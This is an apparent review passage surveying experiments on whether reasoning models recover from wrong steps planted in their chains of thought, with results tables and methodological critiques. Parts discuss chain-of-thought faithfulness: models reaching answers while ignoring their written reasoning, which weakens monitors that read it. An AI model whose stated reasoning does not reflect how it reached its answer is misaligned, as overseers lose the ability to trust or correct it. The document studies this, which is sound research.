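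The eight tested models scored 0 to 11.4 percentage points lower when they had to continue from the seeded first step, a loss of zero to six of the 53 questions. Qwen3-8B solved 18 questions without the seed and 12 with it. Skywork-OR1-32B and Light-R1-32B-DS each solved five fewer with the seed, and four other models solved two or three fewer. Qwen3-235B-A22B solved 25 both with and without the seed.

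Every score is a whole number of questions out of 53, which is consistent with one run per question. If so, luck could explain much of any single model's loss. It is less likely to explain why seven of the eight models solved fewer questions and none solved more, though the models aren't fully independent (Skywork-OR1-32B and Light-R1-32B-DS both come from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B). Across all eight models, the number of solved questions fell by 18 per cent, from 147 to 121. Qwen3-235B-A22B's total didn't change, but the model could have lost some questions and gained others.

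LaBoR's filter can both raise and lower the measured loss. It keeps first steps that two models couldn't recover from, which should make the test harsher. But it also keeps questions that are hard in themselves, and a wrong answer doesn't add to the loss if the model would have missed the question anyway. The October version of the paper no longer includes the benchmark.

### Why some wrong starts do more damage

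Three of these tests included R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, so its results can be compared across them. When the model was given an entire wrong solution by the 1.5B model, its accuracy was less than half of the baseline. When only the final number was wrong, it recovered in 85.8 per cent of runs. When given LaBoR's unfinished first steps, it solved ten questions instead of twelve. The tests used different questions, so these figures don't give a precise ranking, but the most damaging seed combined a wrong answer with a full set of wrong steps to support it.

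Yang and colleagues' results with misdirecting thoughts also suggest that a longer wrong start is harder to recover from. These thoughts usually misstate the question in their opening lines, so a version cut to 10 per cent of its length already contains the basic error. Yet the full version, which works out an answer from that error, hurt performance more. The researchers didn't shorten the incorrect thoughts, because a cut might have removed the mistake, so it remains unclear how long a wrong solution to the right question must be before a model stops recovering from it.

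## Can a model recover from one wrong step?

Most reasoning models recover from a single wrong step in otherwise sound reasoning. In experiments by von Recum and colleagues, they reached the right answer almost as often after a wrong step as after a correct one. These experiments differ in several ways from those in which the whole start of the reasoning was wrong, and those differences could explain why the results seem to conflict.

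### Changing one step of a successful solution

Von Recum and colleagues cut each successful chain of thought at one of five points, changed the last step before the cut, and let the same model continue. A step here is roughly a paragraph, because reasoning models usually separate steps with a blank line.

The researchers made seven kinds of change. Three should mislead the model. In these, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model without reasoning training, adds a wrong step, invents a false mathematical fact, or starts reasoning about an unrelated topic such as Viking longships. Two add noise, either a paragraph from Wikipedia or random characters scattered through the step. The other two should be harmless, either a correct step from Qwen2.5 or a paraphrase of the whole chain up to the cut.

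They tested nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Besides the 600 mathematics problems, they used 231 science questions and 326 logic puzzles, again only ones that every model had solved. They kept at most 20 mathematics problems with any one answer, so that guessing common numbers wouldn't help much. They ran eight continuations of every altered chain, for a total of about 2.9 million runs.

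The main measure, *majority robustness*, is generous because it requires only five of the eight runs to be right. A model with an 80 per cent chance of success on each run would pass about 94 per cent of the time, and a problem with three failed runs counts the same as one with none. Most of the models scored close to 100 per cent on this measure in most tests.

The paper's detailed tables seem to give the share of single runs that were right, which is easier to interpret. One common value in the mathematics results is 99.6 per cent, which is not a possible share of 600 problems (597 would be 99.5 per cent and 598 would be 99.7). These are the shares for mathematics when the change came after 10 per cent of the chain:

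| Model | Correct step | Wrong step | Invented fact | Paraphrase | Unrelated opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 85.1% | 81.6% | 82.9% | 79.1% | 82.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 96.8% | 98.4% | 86.3% | 94.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93.3% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 77.9% | 90.5% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 99.3% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 81.3% | 91.8% |
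| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 91.9% | 93.8% | 93.3% | 91.3% | 92.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.8% | 97.5% | 98.6% | 83.2% | 94.1% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 48.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 96.6% |
| Average | 96.0% | 95.3% | 96.1% | 86.5% | 86.2% |

### How much harm a wrong step does

Von Recum and colleagues don't report how often the models succeed when they continue from an unchanged chain, so the closest control is a chain with a correct step inserted. This comparison is good for judging the effect of an error because Qwen2.5 wrote both the correct and the wrong steps. In mathematics, inserting a wrong step lowered average accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points compared with inserting a correct one. Inserting an invented fact did not measurably lower accuracy.

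The effect was a little larger in science and on the logic puzzles. At the same early point, average accuracy in science was 88.6 per cent after a correct step, 87.6 per cent after a wrong one and 87.8 per cent after an invented fact. On the logic puzzles, the averages were 93.8, 91.9 and 91.8 per cent.

Even in the control, where the step was correct, the models failed about 11 per cent of the science runs. Most failures after a wrong step therefore probably have little to do with the error. The researchers argue that failures must come from the interventions, since every model had solved every problem, but a model that solves a problem once can still fail on the next try.

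A small difference in percentage points can be a large relative increase in failures. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a wrong step roughly doubled the failure rate in mathematics, from 1.2 to 2.5 per cent. The largest loss was on the logic puzzles, where the 1.5B model's score fell from 64.6 to 56.9 per cent.

The 1.5B model was the weakest overall, but size made little consistent difference above 7 billion parameters. Llama-Nemotron-8B recovered from wrong steps in mathematics about as often as the 32B models did, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus did worse than several smaller models. Phi-4-reasoning-plus also did worse after correct steps, so it seems to have trouble continuing from any edited chain.

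### Later errors and repeated errors

Models generally did better when the change came later. For wrong steps in mathematics, average accuracy rose from 95.3 per cent when the change came 10 per cent of the way through to 98.1 per cent when it came 90 per cent of the way through. However, accuracy after correct steps rose almost as much, from 96.0 to 98.5 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore comes from having less of the problem left to solve rather than from resisting errors better.

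QwQ-32B was an exception to the general pattern. When a Wikipedia paragraph replaced a step in its reasoning on mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 84.7 per cent with the earliest replacement to 76.5 per cent with the latest.

Von Recum and colleagues also planted up to five wrong steps in the same chain, starting at the 30 per cent point and letting the model write one paragraph between them. They ran this test only on the logic puzzles:

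| Model | One wrong step | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4% | 48.4% | 45.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2% | 89.4% | 84.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.0% | 91.5% | 88.1% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 96.8% | 92.1% | 91.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.4% | 94.3% | 93.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95.9% | 97.6% | 98.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9% | 96.9% | 94.7% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.8% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
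| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.1% |

The losses don't clearly grow with each added wrong step for any model. They should grow if each error made the model more vulnerable to the next. The 7B model lost about 2.3 points for each extra wrong step, close to the 2.6 points it lost when a single step was wrong instead of correct. The 1.5B model lost most of its accuracy at the second wrong step and relatively little after that. However, five wrong steps are a small part of a long chain, and the model could respond to each one before the next arrived.

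### Were the wrong steps wrong?

At least one of them was not. The paper's example problem asks for a two-digit number that, with a 5 written in front of it, becomes 12 less than nine times itself. If the number is $N$, then

$$500+N=9N-12,$$

so $N=64$. The example of a wrong step says that the new number is 500 plus the original and that this is 12 less than nine times the original. That is a correct restatement of the problem.

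Qwen2.5 wrote this step after being told to act as an "evil mathematician" and produce something plausible but wrong. Models sometimes fail to write a wrong step when asked, and von Recum and colleagues don't report checking how often this one failed. They did check the paraphrases and the classifier they used to detect doubt. One example can't show how common the problem is, but it means the measurement probably underestimates the harm.

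Suppose a share $s$ of the supposedly wrong steps were right and did no more harm than the control steps. If a truly wrong step lowers accuracy by $h$ points, the experiment would measure a loss of $(1-s)h$ points. If half the steps were right, the measured loss of 0.6 points in mathematics would mean a true loss of about 1.3 points. For the true loss to be 20 points, about 97 per cent of the steps would have to be right. The mislabelling could therefore change the exact numbers, especially for the 1.5B model, but it probably doesn't overturn the main result.

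The invented facts are a useful second test. In the same example, Qwen2.5 generates the claim that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number formed by putting a 5 in front of it. This is false for every two-digit number. It also contradicts the question, in which nine times the number is the larger quantity, so a model could catch the error by rereading the question. Clearly false facts like this may be easier to reject than a subtle calculation error.

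### Doubt after a change

Von Recum and colleagues noticed that model outputs often cast doubt on the text just after a change. To measure this, they had Qwen2.5 classify whether each of the next 20 sentences suggested that the earlier reasoning contained an error or irrelevant material. In unchanged chains, 15.3% of sentences did. After a change, the share rose sharply, then returned to the usual level within about five sentences. It rose least after harmless changes and more after noise and misleading text.

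After the invented fact about multiplying by nine, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem statement. But it also wrote "Wait" after a correct step from Qwen2.5, then worked through an example and accepted the step. The model seems to write "Wait" in response to unexpected text and only then check whether the text is correct.

The baseline of 0.153 may overstate how often ordinary reasoning expresses doubt. In a validation test, the classifier wrongly labelled 12 per cent of the sentences without doubt as doubtful. At that error rate, only about 4 per cent of the sentences in ordinary chains would express real doubt. The error rate must be lower for some text, since paraphrased chains scored just 0.068. But some of the largest groups of sentences labelled doubtful contain plain mathematics, such as a statement about greatest common divisors.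 These errors make the absolute rates unreliable, though they probably don't explain the sharp rise after a change.

Doubt was also slightly more common in chains that ended correctly. The researchers conclude that doubt helps a model recover but isn't enough by itself. The correlation is weak evidence that doubt helps, because a model that can easily solve a problem is also more likely to detect an error in its reasoning.

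### Why paraphrasing did more harm than errors

The stronger evidence comes from paraphrasing. Paraphrasing the reasoning removed many of its hesitations, and the model then continued in the same confident style, with a doubt rate of 0.076. In mathematics, average accuracy was 9.5 points lower after an early paraphrase than after a correct step, a far larger drop than after wrong steps or invented facts. In science, average accuracy after an early paraphrase was only 77.0 per cent.

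Information lost in paraphrasing could explain part of the damage. The researchers asked GPT-5.1 to compare 100 paraphrases from each subject with the originals, and it judged 93 per cent of the mathematics paraphrases equivalent in reasoning. Some details may therefore be missing, but too few to explain a loss of about 18 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, unless small omissions did a lot of harm.

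The researchers suggest that models with less doubt stop reasoning too early. Seven of the nine models did write shorter chains after a paraphrase, by 22 to 62 per cent on average. But changes in length don't closely match the losses in accuracy. QwQ-32B wrote 44 per cent less and lost almost no accuracy in mathematics, while Llama-Nemotron-8B more than tripled the length of its reasoning and lost 19 points.

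The effect also varied between models. EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B were barely affected in mathematics, and the 1.5B model did better on the logic puzzles after an early paraphrase (72.8 per cent) than after a correct step (64.6 per cent). Paraphrasing changes vocabulary, sentence structure and layout as well as expressions of doubt, so any of these could cause the effect. The researchers could also tell paraphrased chains from original ones with up to 99.6 per cent accuracy from the models' internal activations. This shows that the models represent the two styles differently, but not that the difference lowers their accuracy.

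A more direct test is to add doubt and change nothing else. Adding "Wait" after a wrong step raised majority robustness on the logic puzzles by less than one point. The stronger models had little room to improve, but the result gives only slight support to the idea that doubt causes recovery from wrong steps.

Models may also recover without being able to say where the error is. Von Recum and colleagues tested error-finding separately on BIG-Bench Mistake, in which models have to find the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B found it in only 17.5 per cent of logical deduction problems and 19.6 per cent of bracket-matching problems. Yet in the recovery test, it solved 93.1 per cent of the logic puzzles, which include both types, after an early wrong step in its own reasoning. Those puzzles were probably easier, since every model had already solved them, but a model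 can also recover by solving the problem again. When Yang and colleagues asked models only to judge a piece of reasoning, the models often started solving the question anyway, so the researchers had to write the opening of the judgement for them.

### The cost of recovery

Recovery usually makes the chain longer. Von Recum and colleagues compared the length of each new chain, excluding the inserted text, with that of the model's original chain. Across the nine models, chains were 58 per cent longer on average after a wrong step, but Phi-4-reasoning-plus distorts this average. Its chains grew by 390 per cent after a wrong step and 404 per cent after a correct one, so the error did not cause the growth.

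| Change | Average added length, nine models | Without Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step | 50% | 6% |
| Wrong step | 58% | 16% |
| Invented fact | 64% | 23% |
| Wikipedia paragraph | 229% | 180% |

Excluding Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a wrong step adds about 10 percentage points more length than a correct one, a modest increase for recovering from an error. Wikipedia paragraphs lengthen the reasoning far more, even though they contain no false claim about the problem. The 1.5B model's chains became more than seven times as long after a Wikipedia paragraph.

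Extra length is therefore a poor sign that a model has found an error. Similarly, Liao and colleagues found that models in ordinary runs wrote about as much after a correct first step as after a wrong one.

### Why whole wrong starts do more damage

A model's measured ability to recover can vary widely between experiments. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was right in 96.8 per cent of mathematics runs after an early wrong step, but in only 28.5 per cent when Liao and colleagues changed the number in a finished solution. The table compares four designs: von Recum and colleagues' single steps, Yang and colleagues' wrong solutions, and Liao and colleagues' changed numbers and LaBoR starts.

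| | Single wrong step | Whole wrong solution | Changed number | LaBoR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | All tested models had solved them | A small model had failed at least once in five tries | The tested model had solved them | Two models had failed from the chosen start |
| Wrong text | One step | A full solution and answer | The answer to an otherwise correct solution | An unfinished start, about 1,355 tokens |
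| Sound reasoning before it | 10 to 90% of a successful chain | None | None, but the seed contains a sound method | None |
| Writer | Qwen2.5, following the model's chain | A small reasoning model | The tested model, then edited | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
| Selected as hard to escape | No | No | No | Yes |

Recovery rates after a single wrong step are probably high partly because the problems were easy. If even a 1.5B model can solve a problem, a 32B model can easily solve it again after noticing an error. But easiness can't be the whole explanation, because the changed numbers also came from problems that the tested model had solved. None of the teams tested the same seeded error on both easy and hard problems.

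Selecting errors that are hard to escape doesn't explain the disagreement either. Only LaBoR selected errors this way, and its losses were smaller than those from whole wrong solutions.

Whether a model recovers may depend on who wrote the error, but perhaps in the opposite direction from what von Recum's objection to outside text suggests. Steps written by Qwen2.5, a model without reasoning training, caused some doubt even when they were correct. Yang and colleagues took their wrong solutions from a model closely related to most of those they tested, and the changed numbers appeared in the tested model's own writing. Models may have checked both less because they looked more familiar. No experiment here gave a model the same error in both a familiar and an unfamiliar style.

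Training also affects recovery. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, a study of whether models can work with each other's reasoning, Li and Goyal (2026) found that models trained on a teacher's output can inherit its poor recovery, even when all the training examples are correct. Several models in these experiments were trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and may share its weaknesses. But the same model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, recovered in one experiment and mostly failed in another, so the seed or the problems must explain that difference.

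The amount of sound reasoning before the error is a more promising explanation, although its effect depends on the type of seed. It made little difference for wrong steps inserted between the 10 and 90 per cent points, but much more when the seed was text from Qwen2.5 that started reasoning about an unrelated topic. EXAONE-Deep-32B recovered from such seeds in 48.7 per cent of mathematics runs at the earliest point and 80.4 per cent at the latest. A single misleading sentence can therefore do serious harm if it makes the model lose track of the question, especially when little correct work comes before it. Even at the earliest point, the model already has a tenth of a successful chain, often including a restatement of the problem, so these results don't show what one wrong step would do at the very beginning.

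How complete the error is probably matters most. After one wrong step, the model still has to finish the problem, and later calculations may expose the mistake. If it is given a finished wrong solution, it already has an answer and little reason to continue, which fits R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's short continuations after the changed numbers. Yang and colleagues tested part of this idea by varying the length of misdirecting thoughts, and von Recum and colleagues by adding more wrong steps. Neither team put a whole wrong solution in the middle of a sound chain or a single wrong step before any reasoning, so their results can't separate the effect of the error's completeness from the effect of having no sound reasoning before it.

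## Did the reasoning correct the error or ignore it?

A model can reach the right final answer after a seeded error without correcting the error. It may have been able to answer from the question alone, in which case the written steps made little difference. To tell whether the model corrected the error or ignored it, researchers have to read what it wrote after the error, and they have used different criteria to decide.

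Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, illustrate the three outcomes with a problem about apples. A shopper has 5 apples and buys 3 more, but the researchers change the model's reasoning to say that she buys 7 and has 12. The model propagates the error if it answers 12, starts to correct it if it writes "Wait, the problem says she buys 3, not 7", and bypasses it if it writes "So she has 8 apples total".

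A continuation is harder to classify if the model writes "5 + 3 = 8" and answers 8 without mentioning the 12. The model has replaced the wrong number, but the text doesn't show whether it detected the error. Some researchers count this as a correction and others as a bypass, and the choice can greatly change the results.

### Does the answer change?

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning at all. They had a 175-billion-parameter model answer multiple-choice questions from eight datasets, with chains of thought that averaged only four sentences. In one test, they cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and asked for an immediate answer. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the tested model continued from there.

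In one question, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. After the planted sentence changed 24 to 20, the model calculated 6 per cent instead of 7.2. Since 6 wasn't an option, it chose 4.67, although the right answer was slightly closer to 6.

The scores below are roughly the share of answers that differed from the original one, averaged over the places where the researchers made the cut or planted the mistake:

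| Dataset | Accuracy without reasoning | Reasoning cut short | Mistake added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
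| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model's answers generally depended less on its reasoning in tasks it could already do without reasoning, although the tasks in the middle of the ranking didn't follow this order exactly. But answers can depend on reasoning that barely improves accuracy. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet a planted mistake changed many of the answers.

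The mistake test can't show whether the model corrected the planted mistake or ignored its written reasoning, because the answer stays the same in both cases. A second test shortens the reasoning instead, leaving no planted mistake to correct, yet the datasets rank almost identically on both tests. This suggests that the model ignored its reasoning in many of the cases where its answer didn't change. Changed answers are ambiguous too, because the model sampled new text after each mistake and would sometimes have reached a different answer anyway.

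Lanham and colleagues then compared how often reasoning changed the answer in models of different sizes. On seven of the eight datasets, it changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, reasoning changed the answer less often as models grew and as the sums got easier.

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the size comparison with three families of open models. It found that some small models kept the same answer mainly because they were biased towards a particular option letter. After the researchers adjusted for this bias, accuracy explained 74 per cent of the variation in the measure. This fits the idea that capable models can often produce the answer without reasoning first, but it also means the measure adds little to a plain accuracy score.

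### Recoveries that mention the error and recoveries that don't

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, examined how models recovered from errors in their reasoning. They took correct solutions to school-level word problems, changed one number in a calculation, deleted everything after it and had the same model continue. Three students sorted the recoveries by hand. A recovery counted as faithful if the model pointed out the error, redid the calculation or stated the right value directly afterwards. It counted as unfaithful if the right value appeared later with no visible source, or after incoherent text. Faithful recoveries correspond closely to correction and unfaithful ones to bypass, with correction here including cases where the model replaced the wrong value without mentioning the error.

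The table pools the published results for the four datasets, with each error adding either 1 or 101 to the right number:

| Model | Error | Right answer | Correction | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +1 | 76% | 56% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | +101 | 97% | 87% | 10% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +1 | 64% | 3% | 61% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +101 | 89% | 2% | 87% |
| Llama 3 70B | +1 | 49% | 4% | 44% |
| Llama 3 70B | +101 | 89% | 16% | 73% |

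(Because of rounding, corrections and bypasses don't always add up to the total.)

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus both recovered from most of the large errors, but GPT-4 usually corrected them in its written reasoning, while Claude almost never did. This difference isn't visible from the final answers alone. These models predate long reasoning, so the exact proportions may not hold for current models.

Changing the text around the error also affected corrections and bypasses differently. An instruction to notice and fix mistakes raised Claude's corrections from 3 to 15 per cent of runs and its right answers from 68 to 75 per cent. Scrambling ten letters in the text before the error raised its right answers to 99 per cent but reduced its corrections to below 1 per cent. This effect is suspiciously large for such a small change, and the experiment is worth repeating.

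Yee and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with varying amounts of evidence for the right number in the text. When the error was a miscopied number whose right value appeared earlier, the model corrected it in 66 per cent of cases and bypassed it in 31 per cent. When the error was in a newly calculated number, the model corrected it in 57 per cent of cases and bypassed it in 20 per cent. When the same wrong result appeared twice, corrections fell to 18 per cent, while bypasses stayed at 23 per cent. The drop after a single repetition may help explain why whole wrong solutions, which repeat and build on their errors, do so much damage. But the three groups contained somewhat different problems, so the repetition may not account for the entire drop.

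### Harder tasks

Jia and Mu tested whether the outcome depends on difficulty. They used GSM8K (school-level word problems), MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of varied reasoning tasks). They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly, changed one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through its reasoning, and deleted everything after that step. On GSM8K, they altered a number or swapped an operation. On the other two, they asserted a wrong answer confidently, ruled out the right one, reversed a conclusion, added a misleading analogy or contradicted a factual premise.

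A language model, Claude Haiku, helped to sort the continuations:

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy without changes | Bypass | Correction | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 55.3% | 79.7% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
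| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 40.8% | 7.5% | 29.8% | 62.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BIG-Bench Hard | 40.1% | 17.7% | 16.7% | 65.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 38.5% | 83.9% | 10.9% | 5.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MMLU | 52.4% | 51.3% | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | BIG-Bench Hard | 20.2% | 41.0% | 42.3% | 16.8% |

Within each model, errors propagate more on benchmarks where the model is less accurate. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fits this pattern because it was more accurate on MMLU than on GSM8K, and its errors propagated less on MMLU. Jia and Mu describe it as an exception because of that lower propagation on MMLU.

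Errors planted in this model's steps propagated much less overall, which the researchers attribute to training that encourages self-checking. Another possible reason is that the input still contained the model's whole original chain of thought, which had led to the right answer, because the researchers changed only the steps written after the reasoning block had closed. The result therefore shows little about errors planted inside the reasoning.

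The study counts any wrong final answer as propagation, whether or not the model used the planted step. This matters on hard multiple-choice questions, where some of the original right answers must have been lucky guesses. On college mathematics, Gemma answered 36 per cent of the four-option questions correctly. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, about 59 per cent of its right answers were guesses. If any disturbance made it guess again on those questions, three quarters of the lucky answers would become wrong. The propagation rate would then be 44 per cent even if the model never followed the planted step, compared with the measured 52 per cent. For high-school psychology, where accuracy was 93 per cent, the same calculation gives 2 per cent, compared with a measured 7.5 per cent. Real models don't guess this randomly, but luck could account for much of the difference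 between subjects.

Guessing is a poor explanation for the results on BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic task, because the answers are whole numbers with no options to choose from. After numerical changes, 64.5 per cent of Gemma's answers on this task were wrong, compared with 3.9 per cent on GSM8K. After textual changes, only 18.6 per cent of its multistep arithmetic answers were wrong. Disturbing the reasoning therefore did limited harm by itself, and the wrong numbers probably caused most of the extra failures.

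That comparison also shows that the kind of change can matter a great deal. Jia and Mu nevertheless attribute 98.8 per cent of the variation explained by their statistical model to difficulty and 0.8 per cent to the kind of change. But by a rough calculation from the published rates, the statistical model explains only about 11 per cent of the total variation in whether an error propagates, so other factors account for most of it.

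The size of a numerical error made little difference. Adding 1 to a number did about as much harm as doubling it. This seems to conflict with Yee's finding that models recover more often from large errors, but doubling a small number produces a far less obvious mistake than adding 101.

### Who decides what counts as a correction?

Jia and Mu had Claude Haiku sort all of Gemma's 15,336 recoveries again under four sets of instructions. The share labelled as bypasses ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 per cent. The continuations were the same each time, so the whole difference came from how the instructions defined a bypass.

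Two people then independently labelled 500 continuations. They agreed on 97.4 per cent, so a careful written definition can produce consistent labels. But they labelled 86 of the 119 supposed corrections as bypasses, usually because the model never referred to the planted claim. The sample was chosen to include many disputed cases, so the error rate across all the continuations is probably lower. Still, the correction figures in the table above are likely too high.

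The human check also found that 14 of the 35 continuations counted as propagation on BIG-Bench Hard had reached the right answer, which the scoring software had misread. In a small random sample, the annotators found propagation in 6 of 25 cases on BIG-Bench Hard, 4 of 27 on MMLU and none of 8 on GSM8K. The benchmarks rank in the same order as in the automated scoring, but the effect of difficulty looks smaller.

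When the written reasoning doesn't show whether the model corrected the error or ignored it, the model's internal activations don't yet settle the question. Jia and Mu trained a classifier on Gemma's activations to detect bypasses. It agreed with a human annotator on 66.7 per cent of cases, compared with 60.6 per cent for labelling every case a bypass.

### Wrong answer options in the middle of reasoning

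Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted text that misstated the answer options into the reasoning block of six reasoning models. In some runs the text moved each option to a different letter, and in others it altered the option the model had originally chosen. It began with either "Let me check the options again" or "Wait, a reliable external correction has just come in".

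Another language model then judged whether the tested model had explicitly corrected the text or followed it. The label "followed" is misleading because it covers every run without an objection, including those in which the model ignored the text. The researchers therefore also checked the model's final answer. They counted a run as faithful if the model corrected the text and kept its original answer, or adopted the text and changed its answer to match.

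On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 46 to 58 per cent of runs were faithful, depending on the model. Both correcting the text and adopting it count as faithful, so a high score doesn't mean that a model resists errors. Scores were higher when the model explicitly corrected the text than when it followed it. When the letters had moved, scores were also higher for the text beginning "Wait" (40 to 69 per cent) than for the plain restatement (29 to 46 per cent).

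Many of the unfaithful runs were probably bypasses, in which the model ignored the changed text. In one published example, QwQ-32B was given a new list in which 19 per cent was option C, but it made no comment and answered "B) 19%" as before. In another, it objected to the text but still changed its answer.

Xiong and colleagues found higher scores on their easier dataset, MMLU's questions on global facts, and suggest that models depend less on single steps when the reasoning is complex. This seems to be the opposite of Jia and Mu's result, but "easy" meant different things in the two studies. The global facts questions need little reasoning, yet they ask for obscure statistics that a model may not have learned. Gemma's errors propagated most on this subject, at 53.7 per cent.

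In a separate test, the researchers ended the reasoning with a bare statement that a wrong option was the best answer. On GPQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave that option in 76.8 per cent of cases when it had to answer immediately, but in 23.1 per cent when it could write an explanation first. Some recoveries therefore happen in the explanation, after the reasoning has ended. In those cases, someone who read only the reasoning would expect the wrong answer.

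### Is it good to ignore an error?

A model that ignores an error in its written reasoning gives better answers than one that relies on that reasoning, but its reasoning may be a poor guide to how it reached them. When Xiong and colleagues planted only the wrong conclusion on global facts questions, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave the planted answer in 74.1 per cent of cases and QwQ-32B in 9.8 per cent. The researchers treat QwQ-32B's low score as a problem despite its apparent robustness, because someone who edits or monitors its reasoning has less control over its answer.

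Jia and Mu similarly argue that a monitor may raise a false alarm over a mistake on an easy task, because the model often ignores its written steps. The steps matter more on hard tasks, but the monitor has to catch the mistake before the model builds on it. Explicit correction avoids both problems because the model uses the text and visibly repairs the mistake.

A model that ignores a wrong step may still depend on the sound steps before it, or on new ones that it writes afterwards. One way to check whether recovery depends on written reasoning is to run the same problems without any. If a model recovers in a share $R$ of runs and answers correctly without reasoning in a share $N$, then recovery needed some written reasoning in at least $R-N$ of runs. If $R$ is 95 per cent, that minimum is 5 per cent of runs when $N$ is 90 per cent, and 85 per cent when $N$ is 10 per cent. The near-complete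 recovery that von Recum and colleagues found on solvable problems would be much easier to interpret with that comparison. Lanham and colleagues did test their model with and without reasoning, but after planting mistakes they counted changed answers rather than recoveries, so $R$ can't be calculated from their scores.

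## Why do models miss errors in their own text?

Models often correct an error in a user's message but miss the same error in their own answer. Tsui measured this gap with Self-Correction Bench and proposed two causes, one in the training data and one in how models represent the conversation internally.

### The same error in two places

The benchmark contains three sets of errors. The first has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, each with a wrong answer. For the second, GPT-4.1 put a mistake into the solutions to 1,313 GSM8K word problems and carried it through to a wrong result. The third has 448 harder mathematics problems with wrong solutions that language models had actually produced. Tsui tested 14 open-weight models that either had no reasoning mode or had it switched off. These are their average shares of right final answers:

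| Errors | In the user's message | In the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% |
| Word problems | 88.1% | 18.3% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% |

Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as $1-A_{\text{own}}/A_{\text{user}}$, the relative loss of accuracy when an error is in the model's own answer instead of the user's message. On the word problems, Llama-3.1-8B was right in 65.2 per cent of cases when the error was in the user's message and 1.9 per cent when the error was in its own answer, so its blind spot was $1-0.019/0.652=0.971$. Because the blind spot is based on a ratio, it can be large even when the difference between the two accuracies is small. On the harder mathematics, the same model scored 18.1 and 2.0 per cent, a difference of only 16 percentage points, but its blind spot was still 0.889.

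The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across all the models and datasets, but it varied widely between models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6 per cent of the errors in its own answers, while Qwen3-14B corrected one of the 286. Claude Sonnet 4 had an average blind spot of 41.4 per cent and did worst on the easiest material, where it corrected 99.7 per cent of the user's errors but 42.7 per cent of its own.

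The comparison changes both who wrote the error and whether the model starts a new turn. A model can stop after "The answer is 3" appears in its own answer, but when the user writes the same words, it has to reply, and a reply to a question usually contains an answer. Stopping does seem to matter, because running out of space explains few of the failures. When Tsui raised the limit on the harder mathematics from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, no model's accuracy on its own errors rose by more than 3.4 points. Tsui acknowledges that the two changes always occur together in this design, and therefore makes claims about conversational role, not about whether models recognise their own writing.

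Most reasoning models had a small blind spot, and some had a negative one, meaning they did better when the error was in their own text. R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for example, solved 91.6 per cent of the word problems with the error in its own text and 88.9 per cent with it in the user's message. R1-Distill-Llama-8B was an exception on the trivial questions, where it scored 46.2 per cent with the error in its own text and 90.6 per cent with it in the user's message, a blind spot of 0.49. This may be because a short, finished answer offers little to recheck, which would also fit Claude Sonnet 4's results, but this is a guess.

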